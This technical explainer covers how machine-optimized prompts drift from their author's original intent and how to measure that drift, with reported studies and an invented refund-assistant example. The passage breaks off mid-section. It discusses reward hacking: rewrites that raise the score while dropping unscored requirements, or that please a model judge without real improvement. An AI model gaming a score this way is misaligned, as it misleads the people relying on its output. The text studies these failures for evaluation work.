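# Keeping Machine-Optimized Prompts Faithful to Their Original Task

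## What does a prompt optimizer change, and what counts as the original intent?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every request to a language model. It sets out the task, the tone and format of the replies, and what the model must not do. In a commercial product it can run to thousands of words. The developer adapts the model to a particular job through this text alone, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

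A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites prompts. It starts from a prompt that a person wrote, called the seed prompt, has a language model rewrite it, tests each version on sample tasks, and keeps the versions that score well. The winning prompt often looks nothing like the seed. It can also score higher while dropping, weakening or contradicting something the seed's author wanted. Recognizing when this has happened requires a fairly exact idea of what the author wanted.

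People automate prompt writing because doing it by hand is slow and unreliable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* that it takes expert trial and error, and that small changes in punctuation or phrasing affect a model's performance. The main alternative, training the model further, is expensive, as Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. It is also often impossible, since companies offer many of the best models only through an interface that hides the weights.

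Li and colleagues write the optimizer's job as a maximization:

$$P^* = \arg\max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,g(f(P(x)),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a task, $y$ its reference answer, $P(x)$ the task with the prompt attached, $f$ the language model, and $g$ a metric that grades the reply against the reference. The seed is only the starting point of the search and does not appear in the formula, which reflects the author's wishes only to the extent that $g$ measures them.

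### One round of GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced the optimizer GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, in *GEPA*. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) chose it as a representative prompt optimizer in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. A developer supplies a seed prompt, a set of tasks, a way of scoring replies and a budget of trial runs. GEPA sets aside some of the tasks as a held-out set, which it never shows to the proposer, the language model that writes new versions of the prompt. Each round goes as follows.

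1. GEPA chooses a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the seed. It looks for prompts that hold the best score on at least one held-out task and draws one of them at random, favoring those that lead on more tasks.
2. It runs the task model, the model that will do the actual job, under the chosen prompt on a small batch of training tasks. Agrawal and colleagues used three at a time.
3. The scoring function grades each reply. It may also return a comment, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed criteria.
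4. The proposer receives the current prompt, the replies with any reasoning behind them, the scores and the comments, and writes a new version.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score does not improve, GEPA discards the version.
6. If the score does improve, GEPA scores the version on the held-out set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the held-out set.

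The proposer has short standing instructions to "infer" a detailed task description from the examples and feedback, and to include any specialist facts that the task model may lack later. They contain no instruction to preserve the old prompt's requirements. Each round rewrites a prompt from the pool, so if one rewrite omits a requirement, later rewrites descended from it start from text without that requirement. It comes back only if the feedback mentions it or the proposer happens to generate it again.

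An optimizer can rewrite a prompt drastically. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the seed prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query". GEPA turned it into long instructions for writing search queries, with a statement of purpose, lessons from earlier failures and worked examples. GEPA raised the average score across six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini.

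Two other optimizers that appear often in this literature, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, scored 58.7 and 59.1 in the same comparison. MIPROv2 drafts instructions and worked examples, then searches for the combination that scores best using Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that chooses each trial based on earlier ones. TextGrad has a model criticize each reply and turns the criticism into advice on the prompt. It treats this advice as a "gradient", by analogy with the quantity that shows which way to adjust a model's weights in training.

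Melcer and colleagues doubt the analogy. When they deliberately put wrong reference answers into the training examples, test accuracy did not fall significantly on any of three question sets. They attribute this to optimizers mostly helping with format and general instructions, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short, and rarely learning much from any one question. A correctness score also seldom covers tone, length or what to leave out, so for a good part of the rewriting, the score probably does little to protect the prompt author's intent.

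### Wording, requirements and intent

An invented example helps here. An online shop runs an assistant that answers questions about refunds, and the owner writes this seed prompt:

> You answer customers' questions about refunds. Answer correctly according to the shop's policy. Cite the paragraph of the policy that your answer is based on. Never promise a refund. Reply in JSON.

The prompt has four checkable requirements: answer correctly, cite the policy paragraph, never promise a refund, and reply in JSON (a structured text format that other programs can read). If the shop's score measures only whether the verdict matches a reference answer and whether the JSON is valid, then the citation and the ban on promising refunds are unscored requirements.

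The four requirements come from the owner's intent, which is everything the owner wants from the assistant. The owner bans promises because a clerk makes the final decision. The owner also wants the assistant to reply in the customer's own language and not to reveal details of other people's orders, but didn't write down either of these wishes.

An optimizer may change the wording freely without harm. "Do not commit the shop to a payment" does the same work as "Never promise a refund". Drift begins when a change to the prompt, or to the behavior it produces, departs from the intent. Here is a careful rewrite that does not:

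> You answer questions about refunds from the shop's policy. Count the 30-day limit from the day of delivery, not the day of purchase. Name the policy paragraph you rely on. Explain what the policy provides, but never promise payment. Output one JSON object with nothing before or after it.

The proposer has found two common errors, a miscounted deadline and stray text around the JSON, and fixed them. All four requirements survive. Now a blunt rewrite:

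> You decide refund questions. Count the 30-day limit from the day of delivery. Give a definite verdict, either "We will refund you" or "We will not refund you". Leave out references, conditions and explanations. Output one JSON object and nothing else.

This rewrite forbids the citation and requires the promise. It may well score higher than the careful version, because a short, definite verdict is easier to match against a reference answer. It also keeps the useful correction about the deadline, so discarding the whole rewrite to remove the drift would lose that improvement too.

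This mechanism is plausible. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, ran their optimizer BudgetAPO on HotpotQA, a benchmark that grades replies by their word overlap with a short reference answer. The resulting prompt includes the warning "Any extra words in your reply cost points" and a ban on reasoning and preamble. The score on unseen questions rose from 50.6% to 68.9%. This is an improvement for a benchmark where only the answer is needed, but the same grading would also push an optimizer to drop the citations from a refund assistant's replies.

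### What the seed leaves out

The seed prompt is too poor a record of the original intent to serve as the standard, so not every departure from it counts as drift.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements and so allows several valid but inconsistent behaviors. Their example is a travel adviser whose prompt covers the task, the tone and a ban on handling bookings, but has no instruction to warn travelers of bad weather or visa rules. To see how models handle such gaps, they collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travelers and writing product descriptions. They built an automatic check for each requirement, then wrote prompts that stated ten of a task's 20 requirements and omitted the rest.

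Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They guessed format requirements in 70.7% of cases, but conditional requirements, such as the weather warning, in only 22.9%. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini, which are all old now. The reasoning model, o3-mini, guessed more requirements than Llama did, so current models probably guess more too. The difference between format and conditional requirements seems more likely to last, because special cases are hard to foresee.

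Models meet unstated requirements less consistently, which is more worrying for anyone running an optimizer. When a prompt did not state a requirement, the rate at which a model met it varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Changing the model had a similar effect. After an update, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly double the share of stated ones. The refund assistant may answer Spanish customers in Spanish under the seed prompt and stop doing so under a rewrite. Comparing the two prompts line by line would not reveal this change, because neither mentions language.

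Writing every requirement into a prompt can make models follow each one less reliably. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 requirements in one prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. It may therefore be sensible for an author to leave out what the model does anyway. When Yang and colleagues took requirements from real developers' prompts and left them unstated, the models still met 65.2% of them. If an optimizer deletes a requirement that the model meets anyway, it may change only the prompt's text.

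Different developers also want different things from the same task, so there is no single list of requirements to recover. For this reason, Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators found it important. The original intent is what a particular author wanted for a particular use, and the seed prompt is partial evidence of it.

### From "helpful assistant" to "sole objective"

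Liu and colleagues started every optimizer from the same five words, "You are a helpful assistant." One of their benchmarks, CollIE, asks for short texts that meet exact conditions, such as having certain words in the fourth, eighth and eleventh places. A program passes a reply only if it meets every condition. The proposer received a description of the task, up to three failed examples at a time, and a template stating that the instruction's job is to "make replies score as high as possible". The template also includes the line "Keep what already works", which here can only mean keeping what already scores well.

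The first rewrite that BudgetAPO accepted opens with "Your sole objective is to satisfy exact structural constraints in user requests". It adds that a checker will parse the output and that any deviation scores zero. The score rose from 56.5% to 69.6% on the small fixed set of tasks that guides the search.

In the next round, the proposer wrote two candidates. One told the model to write grammatical sentences and not to force required words into positions that break normal grammar, and it scored 73.9%. The other told the model to "prioritize the exact constraint" where a position rule seems to break natural grammar. It scored 78.3%, and BudgetAPO kept it. The margin was one task out of 23, and the candidates differed in other ways, so the result does not show that asking for good grammar lowered the score. But the checker did not score grammar, so nothing in the search could preserve the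 grammar rule once another candidate passed one more task.

A further rewrite brought the search score to 82.6%. On 200 tasks not used in the search, the final prompt scored 76.5%, compared with 67.5% for the seed. The task model was Gemma-4-31B, and the average over three runs was 74.2%.

The same text and scores can count as drift or not, depending on what the prompt was for. If its job is to do well on CollIE, it is hard to see why the change would be drift. The benchmark tests whether models can satisfy exact constraints, the seed contained no information about that job, and the new prompt does it better. A person who asks for a fifteen-word sentence may not be content with an ungrammatical one, but the benchmark doesn't check for that. If the same five words instead open the prompt of a general assistant for the public, and someone picked CollIE because it was a convenient way to get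 a score, then the new prompt has replaced a broad purpose with a narrow one. "Sole objective" leaves no room for being right, or for being kind to someone who is upset.

It is less clear how much harm the narrowing would do in practice. Liu and colleagues tried optimized prompts on tasks other than their own, using five benchmarks and a different task model. A prompt gained 7.1 points over the seed on its own task and lost 0.3 on average elsewhere. That loss is small, but the benchmarks do not measure courtesy or good prose.

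Other prompts in the same work are easier to judge. For StackEval, a task that puts up to 20 constraints into one request, a different proposer wrote that "Conversational norms, helpfulness, and politeness are secondary" and that the model should discard them in any conflict. "Helpful" was the only quality the seed had asked for, and the rewrite that made it secondary scored only about one point higher. On the same benchmark, MIPROv2 returned a prompt for a different task, predicting missing items from a list of alphanumeric codes, which doesn't fit any reading of the original intent. Yet that prompt scored 74.1%, compared with 77.4% for the seed, a drop so small that the score alone would hardly have revealed the problem.

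Optimization can also bring a prompt closer to the original intent. On MBPP+, a programming benchmark with hidden tests, BudgetAPO first accepted a prompt that told the model to treat the visible example tests as the main specification. A later version put the written description first and warned that the examples cover only a fraction of the required behavior. It scored 76.2%, up from 71.4%, again on a very small set. Programmers generally want code that does what the description asks, and the hidden tests rewarded this to some extent.

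### When the score rises and quality falls

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives notation for the difference between these cases. For a task $x$ and a reply $y$, let $R(x,y)$ be the intended reward, meaning how good the reply is by the author's own lights, and let $\hat R(x,y)$ be the score that the optimizer gets to see. Average each over the tasks and over the replies that the model gives under a prompt $p$, and call the results $J(p)$ and $\hat J(p)$. The signature of over-optimization, as the optimizer moves from prompt $p_t$ to prompt $p_{t+1}$, is

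$$\hat J(p_{t+1}) > \hat J(p_t) \quad\text{while}\quad J(p_{t+1}) < J(p_t).$$

The score rises while the intended quality falls, which nearly matches Biddulph and Carroll's definition of reward hacking as behavior that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. High scores tend to go with real quality early in a search, but strong optimization then pushes toward unusual outputs for which the score is a poor measure of quality.

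A flawed score does not always lead to this failure. If $\hat R$ equals $R$ plus a constant, it still ranks everything correctly, so maximizing $\hat R$ also maximizes $R$. The problem arises when the scorer's errors favor a behavior that the optimizer can reach. The signature also misses some failures, as Wahi points out. An exploit may be present from the start, or it may raise the score without changing quality. In one production system, a rewrite raised the share of explanations that passed a model judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

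Nobody can observe $R$ directly, so people estimate it through separately written tests or expert review. A poor estimate may not show the fall in $R$.

The refund assistant shows how the definition relates to drift. Let $\hat R$ be 1 when the verdict is correct and the JSON is valid, and let $R$ be 1 when a reply meets all four requirements. The shop and the counts below, for 100 customer questions, are invented. The prompt in the last row is the careful rewrite with one sentence added: "Reassure customers who clearly qualify that their money is on its way."

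| Prompt | Replies that pass the score | Replies that meet all four requirements | Replies that promise a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70 | 66 | 0 |
| Careful rewrite | 84 | 81 | 0 |
| Blunt rewrite | 90 | 2 | 48 |
| Reassuring rewrite | 88 | 82 | 4 |

The blunt rewrite shows the signature of over-optimization, because $\hat J$ rises from 0.70 to 0.90 while $J$ falls from 0.66 to 0.02. The reassuring rewrite does not, because both averages are higher than under the seed or the careful rewrite. But it gives four customers a promise that the owner said they must never get, so it has drifted without over-optimization, at least while $R$ treats every failure alike. If one such promise harms the shop more than a dozen wrong answers do, then $R$ itself records the intent badly, and the owner would have to correct it before any average could be used to judge the rewrites.

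## How can drift from the original task be measured?

A developer who has just run an optimizer usually has two prompts and an average score for each. Those averages don't measure forbidden promises, so the four customers who got one from the reassuring rewrite show up only if somebody counts promises. The easiest way to look for drift is to compare the text of the new prompt with the seed. A developer can also check whether each of the seed's requirements survives in the new prompt, or run both prompts on the same tasks and compare the replies.

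### Comparing the texts

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. It can count characters or whole words, as *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) explains. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a number between 0 and 1:

$$d_{\text{edit}}(a,b)=\frac{\mathrm{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

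Word overlap ignores the order of the words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in the two texts, a common version is

$$\text{overlap}(a,b)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is 1 when the texts use the same words and 0 when they share none.

Suppose an optimizer deletes one word from the refund assistant's seed prompt, so that "Never promise a refund" becomes "Promise a refund". Suppose another optimizer replaces the sentence with "Do not commit the shop to a payment", which keeps the requirement. The rest of the 32-word seed stays the same in both cases.

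| New sentence | Words edited | Edit distance, sentence alone | Edit distance, whole prompt | Overlap, sentence alone | Overlap, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Promise a refund" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| "Do not commit the shop to a payment" | 7 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

Both measures wrongly rank the faithful paraphrase as further from the original than the reversed instruction. A developer who rejects any prompt with an edit distance above 0.1 would reject the paraphrase but accept the reversal. Changing the limit doesn't solve this, because any limit low enough to reject the reversal also rejects the paraphrase.

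Embeddings are supposed to get past the wording. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts with related meanings toward similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{e(a)\cdot e(b)}{\lVert e(a)\rVert\,\lVert e(b)\rVert}$$

Here $e(a)$ is the vector for text $a$. A value of 1 means the same direction, and $1-\cos(a,b)$ serves as a distance.

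For ordinary rewording, cosine similarity measures drift better than edit distance. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that rewords questions while trying to keep their meaning, and it compares both measures with a model judge's verdicts on 313 pairs. Cosine similarity tracked the judge's verdicts on whether the meaning was the same, while edit distance was almost unrelated to them.

Negation is much harder to detect with embedding similarity. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a plain negation of it and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. One embedding model gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity to the original of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine models Cao tested gave the negation the higher score, and the ninth scored the two equally.

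The models did better on a larger collection, where they placed a close paraphrase nearer than the negation in 77% of cases. But when people had rated two sentences as only roughly equivalent, the models placed the negation nearer in 52% of cases. An optimizer usually changes a prompt far more than a close paraphrase would, so the 52% figure is probably the better guide.

One explanation, from *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026), is that a single direction has to represent the whole meaning of a text, including a "not" along with the topic and everything else, and that texts are compared by a single number. Newer and larger embedding models have not solved the problem. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested more than 25 models, and some of the tests used wrong sentences that shared nearly all their words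 with the original. The best model picked the right sentence over the wrong one 57.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These errors were not limited to negation.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a tool used in production that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The tool caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and the lowest score was 0.832. A rewrite that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness scored 0.96. In one of the two test sets, every rewrite that weakened "must" to "should" scored higher than any faithful rewrite did.

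The cause is the same as in the table above. In Frias's examples, reversing an instruction the way people naturally do left word overlap with the original at about 0.72, while restating it faithfully in new words lowered the overlap to about 0.06. When Frias built pairs with equal overlap, the two best embedding models rated the paraphrase as closer than the reversal with a probability of 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the task. So embeddings carry information about reversal, but in ordinary writing the amount of rewording obscures it.

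Correcting for the overlap failed. Frias fitted a rule that combined cosine and overlap on the matched pairs, then tried it on the two sets of rewrites from the production test. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one set but only 0.533, close to guessing, on the other, which came from a separate authoring session. The study was small, with ten pairs for each condition, and it relied on a single annotator and one production system. Still, its main result is what Cao's figures suggest, and it weakens the case for using similarity to the seed as a penalty in an optimizer.

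A large movement in embedding space is equally hard to interpret. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, ran a simplified variant of GEPA on formal algebra proofs and graduate-level science questions. On both tasks, the embeddings of successive prompts moved in a consistent direction, with a marked jump near the twelfth round. The final prompts were about twice as long as the first ones and had gained advice on the subject, such as when to use a particular theorem about polynomials. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 100% on the algebra and from 88.9% to 94.4% on the science questions. The prompts seem mostly to have gained useful detail, but the direction of movement does not show whether they also lost a requirement.

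Text distance is also a poor guide to what a model will do. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited the descriptions of 50 programming problems and ran the programs that models wrote from them against the original tests. When they deleted 90% of a description, 85% of the programs still passed. The models could apparently recall the standard solution from the remaining text, especially the function's name. When they hid the name, the pass rate fell to 65%.

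They also flipped single words, such as "max" to "min", which should have changed the program, but only 54% of the programs stopped passing the original tests. In a third experiment, they swapped ordinary nouns for obscure technical terms and measured the change with a composite of four semantic distances. Larger distances were associated with more programs that still solved the original problem. The models date from 2025, and famous programming puzzles are an extreme case because their solutions are widely available online. But text measures will also register a change when a prompt loses a requirement that the model would meet without being told, even though the replies stay the same.

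### Checking requirements one at a time

A checklist avoids comparing whole texts. Somebody lists what the seed asks for, and a judge, usually another language model, reads both prompts and decides whether the new one preserves each entry. Over $N$ pairs of a seed $p_i$ and its optimized version $p_i'$, the drift rate for an element $e$, such as the number of objects in a picture, is

$$D_e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge finds drift in } e \text{ between } p_i \text{ and } p_i'\big]$$

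where the bracket counts as 1 if the judge finds drift and 0 otherwise.

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, did such an audit on prompts for an image generator. Their judge checked for drift in five elements: style, entities, and the entities' attributes, number and relations. It saw the two prompts but not the images or the name of the method. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 64 difficult seeds, in which the judge found drift. The score was DSG, which has a model answer yes-or-no questions about whether the image shows what the original prompt described.

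| Method | Style | Entity | Attribute | Count | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | 10 | 24 | 23 | 7 | 20 |
| Promptist | 5 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| OPT2I | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| EvoPrompt-DE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| OPRO | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GEPA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RATTPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PAG and Promptist are language models trained in advance to rewrite prompts for other scores. The remaining methods have a general language model write and revise candidate prompts. RATTPO, Kim and colleagues' own method, adds a step in which the model guesses what raises the score. With a different score, ImageReward, which imitates human preferences, each method drifted on any given element in at most 4 of 64 prompts. Those seeds were only about five words long, so they had few details that could be lost.

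The search methods appear to have done very well, but under conditions that favored them. The score judged each image against the original prompt, so dropping an object from the prompt was likely to lower the score. Most of the search methods were also instructed to preserve the meaning. Kim and colleagues gave GEPA the original as an "immutable semantic reference", whereas GEPA's standard instructions contain nothing similar. The low figures suggest that a proposer can keep a short description intact when it is instructed to and the score rewards it. They don't measure how much an optimizer drifts without those two aids.

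The judge's rules also made drift hard to find, because additions did not count. RATTPO turned "A car drives on a road" into a classic cream-colored car on a sunlit Mediterranean road among olive trees and lavender fields. Someone who had imagined a different scene might object, but the rules barred the judge from marking drift on the basis of "possible unspecified intent". That is defensible, because a judge who guesses at unstated wishes will find drift in almost any prompt, but it means the audit measures only contradictions of what the seed states.

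Omissions are a bigger problem. The definitions for style, entity and attribute treat removal as drift, but the final rule told the judge to answer "yes" only when the new prompt contradicts or incompatibly changes a stated constraint. A count or a relation could therefore disappear without being marked as drift. The 64 also include seeds that specified no number, which are scored as having no count drift and make the figures in that column look even better.

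Leaving a detail out of an image prompt may do little harm, since an image generator often fills it in sensibly. In a system prompt, though, omission is one of the main ways to lose a requirement. If an optimizer removes "Cite the paragraph of the policy" from the refund prompt without replacing it, a judge who followed the final rule would report no drift. A checklist for system prompts therefore needs separate labels for requirements that the new prompt keeps, weakens, drops or contradicts.

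In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested how well model judges detect small changes of meaning. He made one change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" or "often" to "always", and asked four model judges whether the altered passage preserved the meaning of the source. The judges first saw the passage with only that change, then a version in which a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. Finally, they saw the reworded version again, with an added instruction to check claims, qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and the like. The table gives the share of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved.

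| Judge | Planted change alone | Same change inside a broader rewrite | Broader rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The middle column is the one that should worry a developer, because an optimized prompt is nearly always a broader rewrite. The judges sometimes detected the change. DeepSeek identified a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in one rewrite but still approved it. With the checklist, it rejected the same text, citing the shift.

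The checklist takes little effort and the improvement is large, which is a strong reason to ask about each requirement separately. A single overall similarity score leaves the judge to decide how much a reversal matters. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) reports that judges differ widely in how they score a sentence against its own negation, and that one judge's scores shifted with the definition of similarity in its instructions.

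Kaliutau's passages were ordinary English prose, so the percentages may not apply to system prompts, and stronger judges would probably make fewer mistakes. It is also unclear how often the checklist makes a judge reject a good rewrite, because the experiment included no full paraphrases that kept the meaning. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which the only change was an added heading, which hints at overcaution.

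Even a perfect judge of the prompt's text would have missed some of the harm in the refund example. The reassuring rewrite still contains the words "never promise payment", so a judge could reasonably mark that requirement as kept, although four customers in a hundred would still be promised payment.

### Comparing the replies

To find those four customers, the owner has to run both prompts on the same questions and check every reply. For one requirement and $N$ test items, let $s_i=1$ if the reply to item $i$ under the seed meets the requirement and 0 if it violates it, and let $n_i$ be the same for the new prompt. Then

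$$V=\sum_i s_i(1-n_i),\qquad R=\sum_i (1-s_i)\,n_i,\qquad \text{net regression}=\frac{V-R}{N}$$

In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) defined two counts before running their experiments. $V$ is the number of new violations, items that the seed prompt got right and the new prompt gets wrong. $R$ is the number of repairs, items that the seed prompt got wrong and the new prompt gets right.

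Suppose the owner checks one requirement on 200 items, and the seed prompt meets it on 180 of them. The new prompt violates the requirement on 14 of those 180 items and meets it on 8 of the other 20.

| | New prompt meets it | New prompt violates it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed met it | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| Seed violated it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

Net regression is $(14-8)/200$, or 3 points. Someone who compares only the averages sees a fall from 90% to 87% and may accept it for a higher score elsewhere, without learning that 14 items that used to work now fail. With six more repairs, both prompts would average 90% and net regression would be zero, although the same 14 customers would be worse off. Reports should therefore always give $V$ and $R$ next to net regression.

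Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. To measure this noise floor, the owner runs the seed twice and counts new violations between the two runs. In Han and Kim's experiments, the noise floor was at most 0.7% of items, which would be one or two items out of 200. Fourteen is far above that. The floor will be higher when the model's settings allow more randomness, so each developer has to measure it for their own system.

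The noise floor can't show whether the new prompt is worse on average. Of the 22 items that changed, 14 got worse and 8 got better, and a fair coin tossed 22 times would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. The owner can be fairly sure that the new prompt behaves differently on particular items, but needs more than 200 items to establish a 3-point loss. It therefore makes sense to read the 14 worse replies. They may also share a cause, since one early failure, such as a reply that breaks off before the answer, can count as a violation of several requirements.

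Another way to use the same table is to look only at what the earlier prompt got right. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, do this in their optimizer HAPO. Let $S_{t-1}$ be the set of items that the prompt from round $t-1$ solved, and $F_t$ the items in that set that the next prompt fails. Then

$$\text{Retention}(t)=\frac{|S_{t-1}\setminus F_t|}{|S_{t-1}|},\qquad \text{Drift}(t)=1-\text{Retention}(t)$$

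In the example, retention is $166/180$, or 92.2%, and drift in HAPO's sense is 7.8%. Neither figure includes repairs, so improvements on other items cannot cancel the losses.

HAPO stops the search when drift exceeds 10%, but it compares each prompt only with the one from the round before, so small losses can add up. The new prompt in the example would pass. If six successive rounds each lost 7.8% of the seed's remaining successes and regained none, only 61% would be left, yet no single round would have exceeded the limit. Averaging drift over the rounds, as HAPO also does, would still give 7.8%. Comparing every prompt with the seed as well would fix this with little extra work, since the seed's results are already recorded. HAPO also counts an item as solved when the answer is correct, so its formulas protect an unscored requirement only if a developer adds a check for it. Chen and colleagues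 report that HAPO achieves higher accuracy than several other optimizers, but they give no measured values of retention or drift.

Counting violations requires a check for each requirement. Without one, a developer can still ask whether the replies have changed at all. When the model chooses from a few fixed answers, the simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items on which the answer changes. It misses changes in how likely each answer is. If the probability of "refund due" falls from 0.95 under the seed to 0.85 under the new prompt, the likeliest answer is the same, but three times as many customers will get the other one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence registers such shifts. For answer probabilities $P$ under the seed and $Q$ under the new prompt, it is

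$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

It runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for answers that never coincide. In this case it is about 0.02.

Free text allows too many possible replies to list their probabilities, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample replies under each prompt. They measure how similar the first prompt's replies are to one another and to the second prompt's replies. If the prompts make no difference, the two sets of similarities should look alike. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffle the replies between the prompts many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

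Rauba and colleagues note that the test can find only differences that affect the similarity measure, and they mostly use the cosine similarity of embeddings. Negation is again a problem, because "We will refund you" and "We will not refund you" may get nearly the same vector, even though that difference matters most to this shop.

A prompt can diverge from the seed by correcting its mistakes or by introducing new ones, so divergence alone is neither good nor bad. Harmless rewording can also produce a surprising amount of it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. The answer changed almost as often, on 14.1%, when they paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

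A developer who measures divergence should therefore use two baselines, the repeated run of the seed and a paraphrase of the seed that someone has checked for meaning. If the optimized prompt changes the answers no more than the paraphrase does, there is little reason to blame what the optimizer added or removed. The change in behavior still matters, for example if a customer gets a forbidden promise, even when the paraphrase would have caused it too.

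### What to compare with

All of these measures need a reference, and the available references capture only part of the owner's intent. The seed prompt is the easiest to obtain, but it leaves out some of what the owner wants, such as replies in the customer's own language.

The seed's behavior may include that habit if the task model has it anyway. It also includes the seed's mistakes. In the 200-item example, where the seed failed 20 times, a measure of divergence would count the new prompt's 8 repairs as departures, along with its 14 new violations. If the seed already violates a requirement on most items, the new prompt can add violations only on the few that remain, so a low count of new violations is weak evidence that it is faithful.

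A list of requirements can separate good habits from mistakes and can include wishes missing from the seed. But it covers only what its writer thought of, and each entry needs a check and some test items where it matters. If the refund shop's owner added "reply in the customer's language" to the list but every test question were in English, the measured drift would still be zero.

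## Do optimizers break requirements that their score leaves out?

Han and Kim devised their counts of new violations and repairs for an experiment on this question. They fixed the hypotheses, checks and statistical tests before the main runs, so they could not choose a measure after seeing which one showed an effect. By those criteria, all three optimizers they tested broke requirements, with net regression in citations as high as 41.6 points. But when Han and Kim examined the replies, they found support for a much narrower conclusion.

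### Four requirements outside the score

Han and Kim ran each of three optimizers (GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad) three times on each of three benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several paragraphs. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer. IFEval has requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the proposer.

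For the two question benchmarks, the seed prompt briefly described the task, then stated each requirement in one sentence. The model had to reply with a single JSON object "and nothing else", keep the answer to at most 20 words, and write "UNANSWERABLE" if the text did not contain enough information. On HotpotQA, it also had to list the titles of the paragraphs that supported its answer.

The search scored prompts by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, and used only questions that had an answer. It therefore did not reward citations or admissions that the text was insufficient. It did favor short answers indirectly, because long answers rarely match the reference exactly. After the search, Han and Kim used code to check each requirement on separate test questions.

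On HotpotQA, exact match rose from 19.3% with the seed prompt to between 40.6% and 53.6% with the optimized prompts. But citations regressed by a net 10.7 points with TextGrad, 22.3 with GEPA and 41.6 with MIPROv2, far above the noise floor of 0.7%.

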